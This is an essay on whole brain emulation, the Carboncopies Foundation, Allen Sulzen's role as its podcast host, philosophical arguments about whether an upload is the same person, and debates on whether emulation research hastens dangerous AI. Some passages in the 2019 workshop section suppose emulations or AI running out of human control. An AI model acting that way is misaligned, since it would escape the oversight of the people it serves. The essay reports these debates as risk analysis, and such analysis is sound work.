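# Allen Sulzen and the ethics of whole brain emulation at the Carboncopies Foundation

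## Brain emulation, the Carboncopies Foundation and the record of Sulzen's part

Whole brain emulation (WBE) is a proposed technology for reproducing the functions of a particular brain in another substrate, most likely a computer, using data about that brain's structure and activity. The resulting system is called an emulation. Many people call WBE mind uploading, a looser term for moving a person's mental life from a biological brain to an artificial one. Nobody has emulated a human brain, or even a worm's. Philosophers and neuroscientists already debate the ethics, including whether an emulation would be the same person as the one whose brain supplied the data, whether it could suffer, how anyone could consent to the procedure, and whether researchers should be hurrying towards it.

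The Carboncopies Foundation, a small American nonprofit, has run public workshops on these questions since 2018. Allen Sulzen hosted the foundation's podcast when it began that year, but his documented part in the discussions is small. Most of the arguments come from other people, above all Randal Koene, the computational neuroscientist who co-founded the foundation.

### From a brain to an emulation

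Koene laid out the technical programme in the podcast's first episode, Carboncopies' *This Is Mind Uploading and Why Humanity Needs It* (2018). He took the word "emulation" from computing, where an emulator lets one machine run programs written for another. A web browser runs on many different processors, and its user doesn't need to care how the transistors are laid out. Koene thinks minds are similar. People aren't aware of which synapse (a junction where one neuron passes a signal to another) took part in a thought, so a machine could in principle do the same processing with different parts. His "default hypothesis" is that everything about the mind that matters to human experience emerges from processes in the brain, and he pointed to brain lesions, which cause matching changes in thinking and behaviour. Lesions are good evidence that the mind depends on the brain, but much weaker evidence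 that the right processing on any hardware would produce a mind.

An emulation project would begin by getting data out of a brain. Electrodes can record neurons at work in living tissue, but detailed recordings are still hard to collect. The alternative is to preserve a dead brain, cut it into very thin slices and image them with an electron microscope. Software then traces each neuron from slice to slice, and human proofreaders correct the tracing. The result is a connectome, a map of the neurons and their connections.

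The next step is to turn the map into a working model. A connectome shows which neurons connect, but not how each one responds to the signals it receives. Modellers have to choose a response function for each component and then set its parameters, and in 2018 Koene said that no libraries of such functions existed. This work is called system identification, which means finding a model that turns the same inputs into the same outputs as the circuit under study. Koene gave a small-scale working example from Theodore Berger's laboratory at the University of Southern California, which recorded activity in the hippocampus, a region essential for forming new memories. The laboratory fitted models to the way signals pass between two areas of the hippocampus, using the known anatomy as a constraint. It aimed to develop a prosthesis that could stand in for damaged tissue.

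The last step is testing, which requires deciding what counts as success. Koene's minimum in 2018 was "retaining what our conscious day to day experience is presently like". In a 2025 paper on fidelity, Charl Linssen and Koene proposed many separate tests instead of a single accuracy score, covering network dynamics, behaviour, memory, skills and individual traits. An observer can measure all of these from outside, whereas Koene's 2018 criterion concerned what the emulation would experience.

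He also described two routes to the goal. In scan-and-copy, researchers would record a brain and build the emulation from the record. In gradual replacement, surgeons would replace the brain's parts with prostheses step by step until no biological tissue remained. Koene regards the end state as "ultimately identical" to WBE, though people who agree with him about the engineering can still disagree about who survives each procedure.

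### Where the work stands in 2026

Brain mapping has advanced much further than brain modelling. Carboncopies (2025) reported in its December newsletter that a team at the Janelia Research Campus, with partners at Cambridge and Google, had published a connectome of the entire central nervous system of an adult male fruit fly. It contains 166,691 neurons, which the team sorted into 11,691 types. An earlier map, from a group led by Princeton University, covers about 139,000 neurons and more than 50 million connections in an adult fly's brain. Carboncopies also lists the zebrafish as having a complete connectome.

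Researchers have reconstructed only pieces of mammalian brains. The MICrONS consortium reconstructed one cubic millimetre of a mouse's visual cortex, with about 200,000 neurons and 523 million synapses, after recording the activity of some 75,000 of those neurons while the mouse looked at images. A cubic millimetre yields on the order of a petabyte of data (a million gigabytes), and a human brain contains more than a million cubic millimetres. Carboncopies' workshop announcement *AI Safety* (2019) gives a figure of roughly 83 billion neurons for the human brain, about half a million times the number in the male fly's nervous system.

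Researchers have built working models from some of these maps. Philip Shiu and colleagues (2024) simulated more than 125,000 neurons of the fly's brain, using a fairly simple model of how a neuron fires. When they fed in artificial taste and touch signals, the simulation predicted which neurons drive feeding and grooming, and experiments on real flies confirmed the predictions. Janne Lappalainen and colleagues (2024) built a network from the wiring of the fly's visual system, with 64 cell types and more than 45,000 neurons, and trained its unknown parameters on natural video until it could detect motion. Although the training used no recordings of neural activity, the simulated cells behaved like the real ones, including two types that respond to movement in a particular direction, and the predictions agreed with more than 25 experimental studies.

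These are serious results, but Carboncopies wrote in the same newsletter that there was "currently no validated working model of any brain", including those of simple animals with a few hundred neurons. One such animal is the roundworm *C. elegans*, which has 302 neurons and was the subject of a 2021 Carboncopies workshop titled "The First Emulation?". Carboncopies' statement is compatible with the fly models, because modeling feeding and grooming correctly is far from reproducing everything a fly's brain does, and further still from reproducing what one particular fly had learned.

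Validation is also hard because inferring function from measurements is an inverse problem, which more data will not solve. Many different models can fit the same data, and nobody has the correct answer for a biological brain to compare them with. Konrad Kording, a neuroscientist, argued at a Carboncopies workshop in February 2025 that such problems are fundamentally difficult at scale and may require new molecular measurements. The foundation's response to this problem is the Brain Emulation Challenge. Its software grows an artificial neural circuit, trains a hidden function into it, and simulates the noisy microscope images and electrode recordings that an experimenter would get. Contestants try to rebuild the circuit from these data alone. Because the organisers know what the circuit does, they can score each attempt, first on whether the reconstruction performs the hidden function and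 then on how closely its dynamics and structure match the original. Carboncopies concedes that success on synthetic tissue would not guarantee success on real tissue.

In July 2026, the research summary on the Carboncopies website still described the conversion of brain data into working emulations as "almost non-existent".

### The claim of an uploaded fruit fly

That assessment was tested publicly in 2026, when posts about an "uploaded" fruit fly went viral. In a published reply titled "No, a Fruit Fly has not been uploaded", Carboncopies warned of "Science by Press Release" among people who work on brain emulation and called for agreed standards and success criteria.

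Newer work gives no reason to overturn that verdict. The Allen Institute's *how far are we from human brain simulation* (21 May 2026) puts the achievement perhaps several years off for a small animal and possibly within a lifetime for a human. The institute, a neuroscience research organisation in Seattle, builds large brain simulations itself and has little motive to play the field down. One of them, described in the Allen Institute's *one of worlds most detailed virtual brain simulations*, ran on the Japanese supercomputer Fugaku and covers a whole mouse cortex, with almost ten million neurons, 26 billion synapses and 86 connected regions. It is far larger than any fly model, but it is not an emulation in the WBE sense. Researchers have mapped only parts of the mouse brain synapse by synapse, so the simulated wiring cannot copy that of a particular mouse.

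Human brain emulation is further off. Asimov Press' *Building Brains on a Computer*, an essay sympathetic to the project, calls achieving it within our lifetime "a monumental task" that would require industrialising neuroscience work now scattered across academic laboratories.

### The Carboncopies Foundation

In the fruit fly affair, the foundation argued against hype that might have helped its own cause, but it usually has an interest in encouraging enthusiasm for WBE. Carboncopies exists to bring WBE about. Its stated vision is "an expedited future" in which the technology benefits humanity and individuals, and it asks for donations on that basis. It also offers investors and grant-makers due diligence on neurotechnology companies.

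Koene dates the founding of Carboncopies to 2010. It is a registered charity with headquarters in California. Its *Meet Our Team* page describes it as "100% volunteer-driven", and at the end of 2025 the organisation counted nearly 100 team members, including neuroscientists, programmers, philosophers and students. Koene is its president and chief science officer. The board includes Kenneth Hayworth, co-founder and president of the Brain Preservation Foundation, and Keith Wiley, a computer scientist who wrote a book on the metaphysics of mind uploading.

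Much of the foundation's early programme grew out of a roadmap to WBE published in 2008 by the Future of Humanity Institute, a research centre at Oxford University. The roadmap set out the scientific obstacles and tried to estimate a timeline. According to its *Oxford Roadmap Review* (2019), Carboncopies began a critical review of the roadmap in June 2019 and brought back some of the participants in the 2007 workshop behind it. Carboncopies' *Events* lists eleven workshops and panels between January 2018 and June 2024. Several were purely technical, while others covered metaphysics and ethics, AI safety, consciousness, personal identity and neuroethics. The foundation is now drafting an Ethics Framework for WBE.

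Koene opened the podcast by arguing that the technology could help humans thrive and survive. Neurons respond too slowly for anyone to be aware of events at the scale of a microsecond, he argued, and an emulation need not share that limit. He also thinks humans who cannot modify their minds may come to play "an increasingly minor role" among more capable intelligences. In its December 2025 newsletter, the foundation took the position that accurately reconstructing a brain's structure and function is enough, in principle, to reproduce a person's mind and subjective sense of being, although its events treat this question as open.

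None of this makes the foundation's work unreliable, but it affects how much weight different statements deserve. In the same newsletter, the foundation reported that there was no validated model of any brain and wrote that "the question is no longer whether brain emulation is becoming feasible". The first statement is more credible because it is an awkward admission for an organisation raising money to build emulations. Such an organisation would be expected to write the second.

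### Sulzen as podcast host

Sulzen introduced himself in the first episode, in 2018, as "pleased to host our first series of presentations". He told listeners that Carboncopies was advancing research to "preserve, restore, and even improve your mental experience beyond the limits of biology". He said the road was long but the path was "becoming increasingly clear". He was speaking for the organisation as its host, so these remarks are weak evidence of his own beliefs. According to the episode list that Carboncopies supplied to podcast directories, the next four episodes featured talks by Hayworth and three other scientists on preserving, imaging and mapping brains.

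Sulzen's name is hard to find outside the podcast. Carboncopies did not list him as a team member in July 2026, though this does not rule out an earlier position. Wiley's *Whole Brain Emulation & AI Safety* (2019) named the speakers at that year's March workshop, and Sulzen was not among them. A staff member moderated the audience's calls at the workshop, but the foundation did not identify that person. In July 2026, the *Education* section of the Carboncopies website, which holds the podcast, listed only episodes 10 and 11.

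The fullest record of Sulzen is an interview with Koene from 21 January 2019, Carboncopies' *Mind Uploading in Popular Culture Part I* (2019). Sulzen asked how Koene became interested in the brain. Koene answered that he had settled on memory because "everything that is personal about us is a type of memory", from the events of last Wednesday to the way someone walks or plays the piano. If that is right, a good enough record of the brain's stored changes would be a record of the person. When Koene remarked that deep learning resembles only the way the cortex stores patterns, Sulzen described it as "one of many methods" the brain uses and not an AI system in itself.

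The two then discussed *Transcendence*, a 2014 film about a scientist named Will Caster, played by Johnny Depp, whose mind is uploaded to a computer. Sulzen asked for the "pros and cons" of the uploading scenes. Koene thought the film got the basics right, with researchers recording brain activity and using the data to fill in a model that then responds as the person would. He could not make sense of the equipment, which seemed to amount to an ethernet cable. Sulzen agreed that it would have needed "some really big connections" and guessed that the filmmakers wanted something a layman would recognise. He also said the technological singularity, the idea of an AI that improves itself beyond human understanding, is "different than whole brain emulation, although they're related", and asked Koene to explain the difference.

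One comment from the conversation bears directly on the ethics. Sulzen said the filmmakers had made Caster "very much seem like he was the same guy" from start to finish, and he found this "a pretty powerful representation of mind uploading in film". He was praising a portrayal, and someone who believes that an upload is only an excellent copy could agree with all of it, because such a copy would also seem like the same guy. Koene's account of uploading describes how the emulation would respond, but it also leaves open what became of the person whose brain supplied the data.

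## 2018 to 2020: would the emulation be the same person?

The Carboncopies Foundation held three online workshops over eighteen months that discussed what would happen to the person being emulated. At the first, *Metaphysics and Ethics*, on 15 September 2018, Michael Cerullo, who had developed a theory of personal identity with uploading in mind, gave a two-part talk. Koene, Wiley and Hayworth then joined him for a panel discussion. The panel leaned towards one side of the debate. Koene and Wiley had already jointly defended scan-and-copy, and in his essay *Killed by Bad Philosophy*, Hayworth imagines people in 2110 concluding that their grandparents died because they could not accept that they were physical machines.

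Carboncopies held the second workshop, *Consciousness* (2019), on 14 December 2019. It covered what consciousness is, how to measure it, where in the brain it resides and how an emulated brain could generate it. These questions bear on survival because an emulation that experienced nothing could hardly continue anyone's life. But a conscious emulation might still be a new person, and Carboncopies took up that problem on 15 March 2020 in *What is Personal Identity and how can it Survive Mind Uploading* (2020). The organisers asked what personal identity is, how anyone could confirm it from the first-person and third-person points of view, and how the physical procedure of uploading would affect it. Both events combined recorded interviews with a live panel. Carboncopies named no speakers or moderator in either announcement, so the announcements don't show whether Sulzen took part.

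According to Carboncopies' *Research*, the foundation's metaphysics project began as an attempt to write down success criteria for WBE. An engineer can check whether an emulation remembers a birthday, but whether the person who had that birthday has survived is a different kind of criterion.

Bamford and Danaher (2017), in *Transfer of Personality to a Synthetic Human*, distinguish the first-person question of whether I will continue to exist from the third-person question of whether other people should treat the synthetic Jack as Jack, with his friendships, debts and legal rights. They argue that identity is largely a social construct in both cases, and their model is the Dalai Lama, whose identity Tibetan Buddhists recognise in one body after another. One author thinks there is no truth about the matter beyond people's beliefs, while the other suspects that this leaves something out. The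 argument is persuasive about how families and courts would treat an upload, but it offers less to a patient who wants to know whether she will wake up.

### The robotic twin

In *Would an Upload Be Me, or Just a Copy*, an opinion piece on the Carboncopies website, Michael Ulrich tells a story that separates the two points of view. A machine scans all the information in your brain without harming you. You have accepted that personal identity is nothing more than information, so you expect to live forever through the upload. The next day your "twin" stands beside you, with a silicon brain and a robotic body. Within weeks it leaves on a space adventure that your body could not survive. Over the years it adds upgrades that give it every valued experience of a human body and none of the weaknesses. You grow old and frail, and as death approaches you feel that the twin got the better deal.

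Ulrich points out that if identity is only information, you ought to be indifferent about which of you gets what, which few people could manage. He also asks whether the original or the copy is married to your wife, and suggests that each might receive an equal share of whatever you owned at the moment of copying. With three copies, the original and each copy would hold a quarter. A legislature could settle the marriage and the money, but not the logical problem of identity.

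Call the person before the scan P, the later person in the biological body B, and the upload U. Suppose B is P and U is P. Strict identity is symmetric and transitive, so B is also U. But B is dying in bed and U is not, and one thing cannot be both dying and not dying at the same time. So at least one supposition is false, or "is" does not mean strict identity here.

### The case for calling the upload someone else

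The obvious solution is to say that B is P and that U is a new person with P's memories. The philosopher David Chalmers has given a strong argument for this, which Jonah Goldwater recounts in *Uploads, Faxes, and You* (2021). Suppose a harmless scan of Dave leaves two conscious beings, BioDave and DigiDave. If only one of them can be Dave, it is natural to pick BioDave. Now suppose the technicians destroy BioDave as soon as DigiDave exists. Nothing about DigiDave has changed, and he can't become Dave just because somebody else has died. So DigiDave is still not Dave, and Dave does not survive a destructive scan.

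The argument depends on assuming that only one of the two can be Dave, and on having a reason to prefer BioDave. A popular reason is that BioDave's stream of consciousness continues without a break. Wiley calls the worry that an upload leaves the original identity behind the "copy problem". The magazine Cryonics (2019) reported a talk by Wiley, under the title "Why a Whole Brain Emulation from your Preserved Brain is Probably You", in which he went through the usual grounds for this worry.

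Wiley (2023), in *Nondestructive Mind Uploading and the Stream of Consciousness*, gives a longer version of this argument. The claim that "you" will stay behind your own eyes and watch the upload wake up across the room assumes that "you" are the person in the old body, which is the point in dispute. If the stream of thought before the scan runs A, B, C, two streams continue from it afterwards, and the upload's next thought follows C as smoothly as the original's does. Survival also doesn't seem to need an unbroken stream. Neurons stop working below about 21°C, and doctors have revived patients whose bodies had cooled to below 14°C. Wiley infers that in the record case no neuron fired for an hour, yet nobody thinks the revived patient was a different person.

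This is a good argument against relying on the stream, but a much weaker one against relying on the brain, because the chilled patient woke up with the brain she had before. Wiley also argues that neither person after the scan could be sure from their senses which one they were, since the surroundings might be faked. That may be so, but a painting and a perfect forgery are still an original and a copy even when an art dealer mixes them up.

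The remaining reason to prefer BioDave is continuity of body or of position in space. His brain followed an unbroken path through space from before the scan to after it, and the upload's did not. Ulrich points out that if continuity in space is necessary, information must have a definite volume. He finds no irrefutable justification so far for requiring such continuity, and no logical argument yet against treating all the copies as equally you. He still refuses to dismiss the requirement as an obsolete prejudice. That seems right, because the lack of a proof that continuity is necessary doesn't show that it is unnecessary.

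### Branching identity

Cerullo argues that Dave continues as both BioDave and DigiDave, and that neither has priority. On his theory, psychological branching identity, a person continues wherever there is continuity of psychological structure, meaning the organisation of memory, character and thought. Older psychological theories were much the same but had a clause forbidding branches, so a person with two equally good successors would survive as neither. Cerullo drops the clause. Wiley compares the split to mitosis, in which one cell becomes two and neither is the original.

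The theory still has to answer the proof that B would then be U. Wiley proposes that personal identity should be a one-way relation that runs from a later person back to an earlier one. B and U can each truly say "I was P", but it does not follow that B is U, just as two sisters with the same mother are not each other's mother. He supports the backward direction by noting that memories are only of the past, and that the past is settled while the future is not.

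A one-way relation removes the contradiction, but as Wiley says, it is not identity in the logician's sense. Overlap of memory is not identity in that sense either, even in an ordinary life without copying, because it is not transitive. Wiley and Koene (2015), in *The Fallacy of Favoring Gradual Replacement Mind Uploading Over Scan-and-Copy*, recall a problem that Thomas Reid raised in 1785. A middle-aged man may share memories with the boy he was and with the old man he will become, although the old man remembers nothing of the boy.

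The philosopher Derek Parfit reached a different conclusion in 1984. He argued that what matters in survival is Relation R, meaning psychological connectedness and continuity, rather than strict identity, and that one person can bear this relation to two successors. Hayworth seems close to this view. Carboncopies' *From Brain Preservation to Reconstruction* records him telling a workshop in April 2018 that, if the mind is computational, there is "no further fact" about personal identity beyond the facts about the copy. Parfit and Wiley seem to differ mostly in wording. Both accept that each successor has the right psychological connection to the person before the scan, but Wiley calls this identity because people are so deeply inclined to do so, while Parfit does not.

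### Gradual replacement or scan-and-copy

Many people who would refuse a scan think they could survive having their neurons swapped for artificial ones a few at a time. Wiley and Koene set out to show that this preference has no metaphysical basis. They assume that both procedures work perfectly and produce the same artificial brain, identical down to the last atom, so any difference in who survives must come from how that brain was made.

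Their argument uses a halfway case, instantaneous replacement. Tiny devices enter the brain, one for each neuron, and each learns its neuron's behaviour by observing it. Then someone flips a switch and they all take over at once. One difference from scan-and-copy is distance, since the scanned brain's successor might be across the room. But a device cannot sit exactly where its neuron sits, so even here every function moves some 10 to 100 microns. Anyone who thinks distance matters has to say at what distance survival stops. A sharp cutoff looks arbitrary, and a gradual blend would mean that two identical brains contain different percentages of Dave because one was built further away. Wiley and Koene conclude that distance is irrelevant.

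They add that the tiny jumps add up to hundreds or even thousands of kilometres across billions of neurons, so a few metres should not trouble anyone. This part of the argument is weak because no single neuron moves that far, just as nobody travels 40 kilometres when 80,000 people in a stadium each shuffle half a metre.

The other half of the argument concerns speed. Replacing a whole brain in 100 days means replacing about 10,000 neurons a second, and replacing it in one day means about a million a second. If the process is sped up far enough, it becomes instantaneous. If slow replacement saves the patient and fast replacement kills her, there must again be a cutoff or a blend between the two, and again neither looks plausible. So slow replacement is equivalent to instantaneous replacement, which is equivalent to scan-and-copy, and a person survives both or neither. Wiley and Koene favour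 the view that the person survives both, but the equivalence does not depend on it.

In *Selective Optimism about Mind-Uploading*, Clas Weber disputes the step about speed. If a garage replaces your car's parts over the years, you still have the same car, but if the mechanics throw every part away one night and assemble the same model from new ones, you have a different car, even if it is indistinguishable from the first. Weber traces the difference to immanent causation, in which an object's own earlier state brings about its later state. A new part has to work alongside the old parts for a while before it becomes part of the old object.

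Weber illustrates this with an object made of 100 parts, in which a new part needs three units of time to count as an old one. If one part is replaced per unit of time, 97 of the 100 working parts are old after ten units. At five per unit the figure is 85, and at ten it is 70. If all 100 are replaced at once, it is zero. With slow replacement there is therefore one brain whose material changes, while with instantaneous replacement there are two brains, one after the other. Weber accepts that between these cases there must be either a hidden cutoff or a range of cases with no definite answer. He replies that everyone already has to accept this about cars and trees.

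Weber also objects to the importance that Wiley and Koene place on the identical end product. If an atom-for-atom duplicate of you formed by accident on a distant planet, with no causal link to you, it would not be you, so history must matter too. But a scan does provide a causal link, since the upload has its memories because the original had them. Whether that link is enough to make the upload the same person depends on one's theory of persons. Weber's positive case requires the link to run through a continuing piece of hardware, a premise he calls plausible but not beyond dispute. Koene would reject it, since he wrote in 2011 that the mind's pattern of information "is all that we are aware of being".

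Wiley and Koene have not proved the two routes equivalent, and Weber has not proved that only the gradual one works. If both procedures were technically perfect, this uncertainty would favour gradual replacement for a patient who had to choose. Both routes work if survival requires only a pattern with any reliable cause, but only the gradual route can work if the same brain has to continue. Weber says he would choose the gradual route, and Wiley and Koene's argument does not make that choice foolish, because they explicitly leave practical and strategic reasons aside.

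### Goldwater's fax machine

Goldwater has another objection to inferring that people could survive uploading from the claim that they could survive gradual replacement. As a child, he could not understand how his father's fax machine sent a piece of paper down a telephone line, or why the paper was still there afterwards. The machine had sent only information, which a second machine printed on another sheet. He argues that uploading works the same way, so you can be uploaded only if you are the information and not the thing that stores it. Replacing a brain's parts transmits nothing to anywhere else, so he denies that "gradual uploading" is uploading at all. On his view, a person who survived it would be a cyborg. Weber calls this a verbal issue, and for the patient it probably is. But Goldwater is right that surviving a change of parts does not show that anyone could survive being transmitted.

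Goldwater's main claim is that uploading can preserve a person only if persons are like books, which scanning can preserve, and not like paintings, which it can't. A book is an abstract object that can exist in many copies at once, so it survives if the first copy burns and others remain. A painting is a concrete particular, a single thing in a single place, and it is lost if the canvas burns, however good the reproductions.

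The leading theories of personal identity imply that a copy of a person is not that person, just as a copy of a painting is not the original. Some philosophers take a person to be a soul, others a biological animal, and others something that an animal's body constitutes. The psychological theory, which goes back to John Locke, has the same implication, even though it seems to favor uploading. As the philosopher Eric Olson describes the usual reasoning, an upload's mental states would resemble yours and be caused by them, much as your states today were caused by yesterday's, so on this theory the upload would be you. Goldwater answers that talk of "transferring" memories confuses moving them with copying them. In Locke's own example, a prince's soul enters a cobbler's body and carries the prince's memories with it, and in modern versions surgeons transplant a brain. In both cases the thing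 that holds the memories moves, like a posted letter, whereas uploading produces a copy, like a fax.

One reply, which Wiley gives, is to accept the conclusion and say that persons are abstract. He treats identity as a type, a pattern that can have many physical instances, or tokens, as the word "the" has many tokens on a page. He and Koene had compared persons to books and songs six years before Goldwater's article, and *Branching Is Not a Bug; It's a Feature*, a paper on legal and moral responsibility, also uses types and tokens to allow for branching. Goldwater himself answers two objections to the view. Parfit objects that nobody could love a type, and Goldwater replies that people love symphonies. Olson objects that abstract objects never change or do anything, and Goldwater replies that authors revise novels and that an abstract person could act through a body.

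The type view has trouble explaining how a person stays the same over time, however. Ulrich's twins share a pattern only at the moment of copying. After that they see and think different things, and Wiley accepts that they become two types. But everyone's pattern changes from day to day, even without copying. Something other than sameness of type must therefore connect a woman today with the same woman last year, and that connection will mostly explain why she is the same person.

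The better reply gives up strict identity, a move Goldwater mentions and deliberately sets aside. His argument shows that a concrete person before the scan cannot be identical to a second concrete person after it, but it does not rule out the second standing in Relation R to the first, or in Wiley's backward relation. These relations can hold between two people, so neither person has to be abstract. This reply does not refute Weber, who can still insist on a continuing brain, but it removes the need to treat people as abstract objects, like books.

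It also explains why Ulrich's old man is entitled to feel left out. Before the scan, he had reason to care about both of the lives that would follow. After the lives separated, the twin did not share his new memories and plans, and the twin's adventures were not a continuation of his old age. Branching identity therefore does not require the indifference that Ulrich thought it did.

The person deciding whether to have the scan gets less guidance. She wants to know what will happen to her, and any consent she gives depends on the answer. Wiley regards "who will I become?" as close to nonsense and tells her to ask instead how the later people will feel about her. There will be two of them, one who feels that the procedure worked and one who is still in the old body.

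## 2019 to 2023: should emulation research be sped up?

People will face that choice only if someone builds the technology, and Carboncopies exists to get it built sooner. Some people who worry about artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that can do nearly everything a human mind can, have also wanted to speed up the research because they hope emulations would make AGI safer. Others fear that the research would lead to dangerous AI sooner.

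Salamon set out both concerns in an earlier talk for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, *Whole Brain Emulation, as a platform for creating safe AGI*, on joint work with Carl Shulman. Her case for hurrying was that an emulation would start with its original's values, whereas designing a powerful AI that leaves room for people looks very hard. Emulations might also allow more time for safety work. If one country led an arms race by four years, as she said the United States did with the nuclear bomb, and its emulations ran a thousand times faster than people, they would have 4,000 years of thinking time to design a safe AI. She admitted that human values have a downside, which she illustrated with a picture of marching soldiers.

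She was least sure that anyone could make emulation come first. Emulation needs better hardware, brain imaging and computational neuroscience, and progress in any of these also helps people build AI modelled on the brain. A funder would have to know which technology the money would help more.

### The March 2019 workshop

Carboncopies discussed these questions on 16 March 2019, less than two months after Sulzen asked Koene how WBE differs from the singularity. Koene gave the opening talk and interviewed three guests. Wiley, who sat on the panel, wrote the summary.

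Koene began with the "FOOM" scenario, a singularity that comes too suddenly for anyone to control. Emulation might let people keep pace. But a single malicious person might be the first to upload and then dominate everyone else, or brain research might give AI developers the insight they lack. In its announcement, Carboncopies said that people who warned of a runaway emulation, or of brain research hastening runaway AI, had not made clear how either would happen.

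Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype and of two organisations concerned with existential risk, doubted that emulation would help people keep up, saying that little could have kept horses competitive with cars. He also suggested that an emulation might get out of control by giving up part of its humanity for some other advantage, which could produce a set of highly capable minds that are not quite human. This is a serious problem for the argument from human values, since an emulation keeps its original's values only as long as nobody edits them out. Tallinn wanted researchers to coordinate more and to keep as many options open as possible.

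Anders Sandberg of the Future of Humanity Institute was less worried about brain research. He and Koene concluded that WBE work would not necessarily help AI developers much. Wiley's explanation is that an emulation project can succeed by reproducing what neurons do at a low level, without discovering how they add up to intelligence. Sandberg pointed out that even a proof that AGI is worth building would not show that a safe version is easier to build than a dangerous one. He wanted the dangers to appear early, while AI is still manageable. He thought the worst case would be AI that worked well until it became dangerous and nobody could stop it. Yet he also worried that writing about existential risk might slow AI research, which some readers of that writing want.

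Ben Goertzel, chairman of the OpenCog Foundation and of a conference series on AGI, was more immediately concerned about the narrow AI already in use. He summed up its purposes as selling, spying and killing, and feared what an AGI developed from it would be like. He favoured democratic control of AI, an idea Wiley distrusts because majorities can turn on minorities. Goertzel considered emulation a terrible way to develop self-improving AI and expected engineered systems to do better. If he is right, an emulation is unlikely to run out of control, but also unlikely to keep up with engineered systems.

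Carboncopies had also asked whether people could make AI safer by merging with it, either through a fast link between a living brain and a computer or by joining an emulation to an AI. Koene wondered whether anyone could predict how merging would affect each side. Tallinn's remark about horses is the closest thing to an answer in Wiley's summary, which gives no view on merging from Sandberg or Goertzel. One reason for doubt, found in the announcement itself, is that a typical neuron sends at most about 100 signals a second, which a faster cable would not change. But *Digital people could make AI safer*, an essay sympathetic to emulation, suggests that brain-computer interfaces could arrive long before any emulation and might help with alignment, the problem of getting AI systems to pursue the goals people want them to.

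### The danger of getting partway

A sharper case against hurrying has since appeared. *A case that whole brain emulation research is net harmful*, a 2026 essay posted on LessWrong and the EA Forum, two discussion sites used by many people who work on AI risk, grants almost everything Salamon hoped for. It accepts that a true human emulation would be powerful, would have roughly human values, and might be able to stop a dangerous AGI, but argues that the harm comes from the research leading up to it.

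Scientists will learn to reproduce some of the brain's many kinds of parts and processes years before others, so they will be able to reproduce some of what makes human brains so capable well before they can emulate a whole person. AI companies are best placed to exploit a partial emulation, which may lack whatever makes people care about one another. The author concludes that solving the whole problem would be great, solving between 5% and 95% of it would be "quite bad", and a project that makes much progress is far more likely to end up in that range. The usual way of filling gaps in the data makes this worse, because modellers train the unknown parts until the system performs well, and it is easier to train a system to be useful than to be like a human.

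Partial success will almost certainly come first. But the percentages are only illustrative, and the claim that partial emulations would be powerful is a forecast. The author concedes that AI has taken little from neuroscience so far, but says this is because neuroscience has not yet got very far. There would certainly be buyers. SiliconANGLE's *AI startup Flourish reportedly raises $500M round backed by Jeff Bezos* (2026) put the value of Flourish, which is developing brain-inspired AI, at $2.5 billion. But Flourish is seeking models that use much less power, and investors' enthusiasm doesn't show that the brain contains better methods than AI companies already have.

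One reader of the essay replied that a sensible project would begin with flies and mice, and that an emulated mouse would never become a superintelligence. The author answered that somebody else could enlarge the mouse's cortex and train it. The reader also argued that AI companies are advancing quickly anyway, so leaks from brain research would hardly matter. The author had a stronger answer to this, which was that the plan to rescue humanity with an emulation depends on human brains being able to do something decisive that AI cannot. If they can, a project that gets close to an emulation will have put that ability into a computer, where others can take it. If they can't, the leaks are harmless, but the emulation won't outthink AI either.

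This dilemma applies to anyone who wants emulations for their abilities. It applies less to someone who wants to learn about human values, which is Byrnes's main interest in *Connectomics seems great from an AI x-risk perspective* (2023). He theorises that the cortex and some other regions run large learning algorithms, while the hypothalamus and brainstem contain hundreds of specialised circuits, including those behind social instincts. He wants scientists to understand the instincts long before the learning algorithms, because in the opposite order people would be able to build brain-like AI without knowing how to make it compassionate.

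Byrnes expects connectomes to help with the half of this problem where help is wanted. A map of the cortex mostly records what an animal has learned and reveals little about how it learns, but a map of the hypothalamus would show the wiring of its drives. Marblestone and Payne make a similar case for funding in *Mapping the Brain for Alignment*. They point out that the cubic-millimetre samples of cortex mapped so far leave out the deep structures most relevant to reward and sociality. The essay's author has no firm view on projects that only map brains, but thinks publishing a connectome would probably make partial emulations easier to build.

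Byrnes's view of emulation itself is closer to the essay's than to Sandberg's in 2019. He argues that nobody can simulate every subcellular detail, so modellers have to work out which details matter, and they can't do that without understanding how the brain works. He expects that by the time they understood it, somebody would have used that understanding to build an AI. This describes the work better than Wiley's account does, because emulation projects are stuck on choosing and fitting models of neurons, which partly means finding out what can be left out.

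### The 2023 workshop near Oxford

By 2023 many researchers expected AGI sooner than they had before. Foresight Institute's *2023 Whole Brain Emulation Workshop* (2023) describes a meeting on 22 and 23 May at which thirty researchers discussed whether a concerted effort could bring emulation sooner too. Sandberg chaired the meeting with Allison Duettmann, the institute's president, and Koene gave a talk. The organisers said the strategy could work only if AGI was not extremely close, extra effort could speed up emulation a great deal, and the speed-up did not create other risks or ethical problems.

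Shorter forecasts made the strategy more attractive but the first two conditions harder to meet. Lisa Thiergart, an alignment researcher, told the workshop that she had cut her estimate of the time until dangerous AI from ten years to five. Robert McIntyre of the brain preservation company Nectome thought a human brain could be uploaded within five years. He proposed to scan every synapse in a year for less than $100 million and to have transformers, the type of neural network behind large language models, learn the brain's "structural language". He wanted to try simpler brains first.

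David Dalrymple, then at Oxford, presented a plan for a scenario in which AGI was ten years away. It relied on expansion microscopy, which swells brain tissue so that ordinary light microscopes can show its finest features, and on fluorescent tags that mark the receptors at each synapse. He proposed testing the method on slices of human brain and on organoids, small lab-grown clumps of human neurons.

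Thiergart and Sandberg questioned Dalrymple about his plan later that year in *Does davidad's uploading moonshot work?*, a written dialogue named after his online handle. He had said the plan might produce human uploads before 2040 "given unlimited funding". He argued that because thought is fast, the processing behind it must be electrical and take place in the membranes and synapses of neurons. A scan would therefore have to record the proteins there, and he put the chance that these would block the project at about 70%. A commenter objected that the argument covers reactions lasting a few seconds, while thinking for five minutes may involve slower changes to the synapses. One of the open questions at the end was whether an upload would, like the patient H.M., be unable to form new memories.

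The dialogue also contains an estimate of the cost. The human central nervous system fills about 1,400 cubic centimetres, or 1.9 cubic metres once expanded elevenfold in each direction. One microscope covers about 10⁻¹⁴ cubic metres a second. Finishing in ten years would take about 600,000 microscopes at $200,000 each, or $120 billion before research and running costs. X-ray imaging at particle accelerators might bring this down to $3 billion, but only if a synapse's receptors can be identified from its shape.

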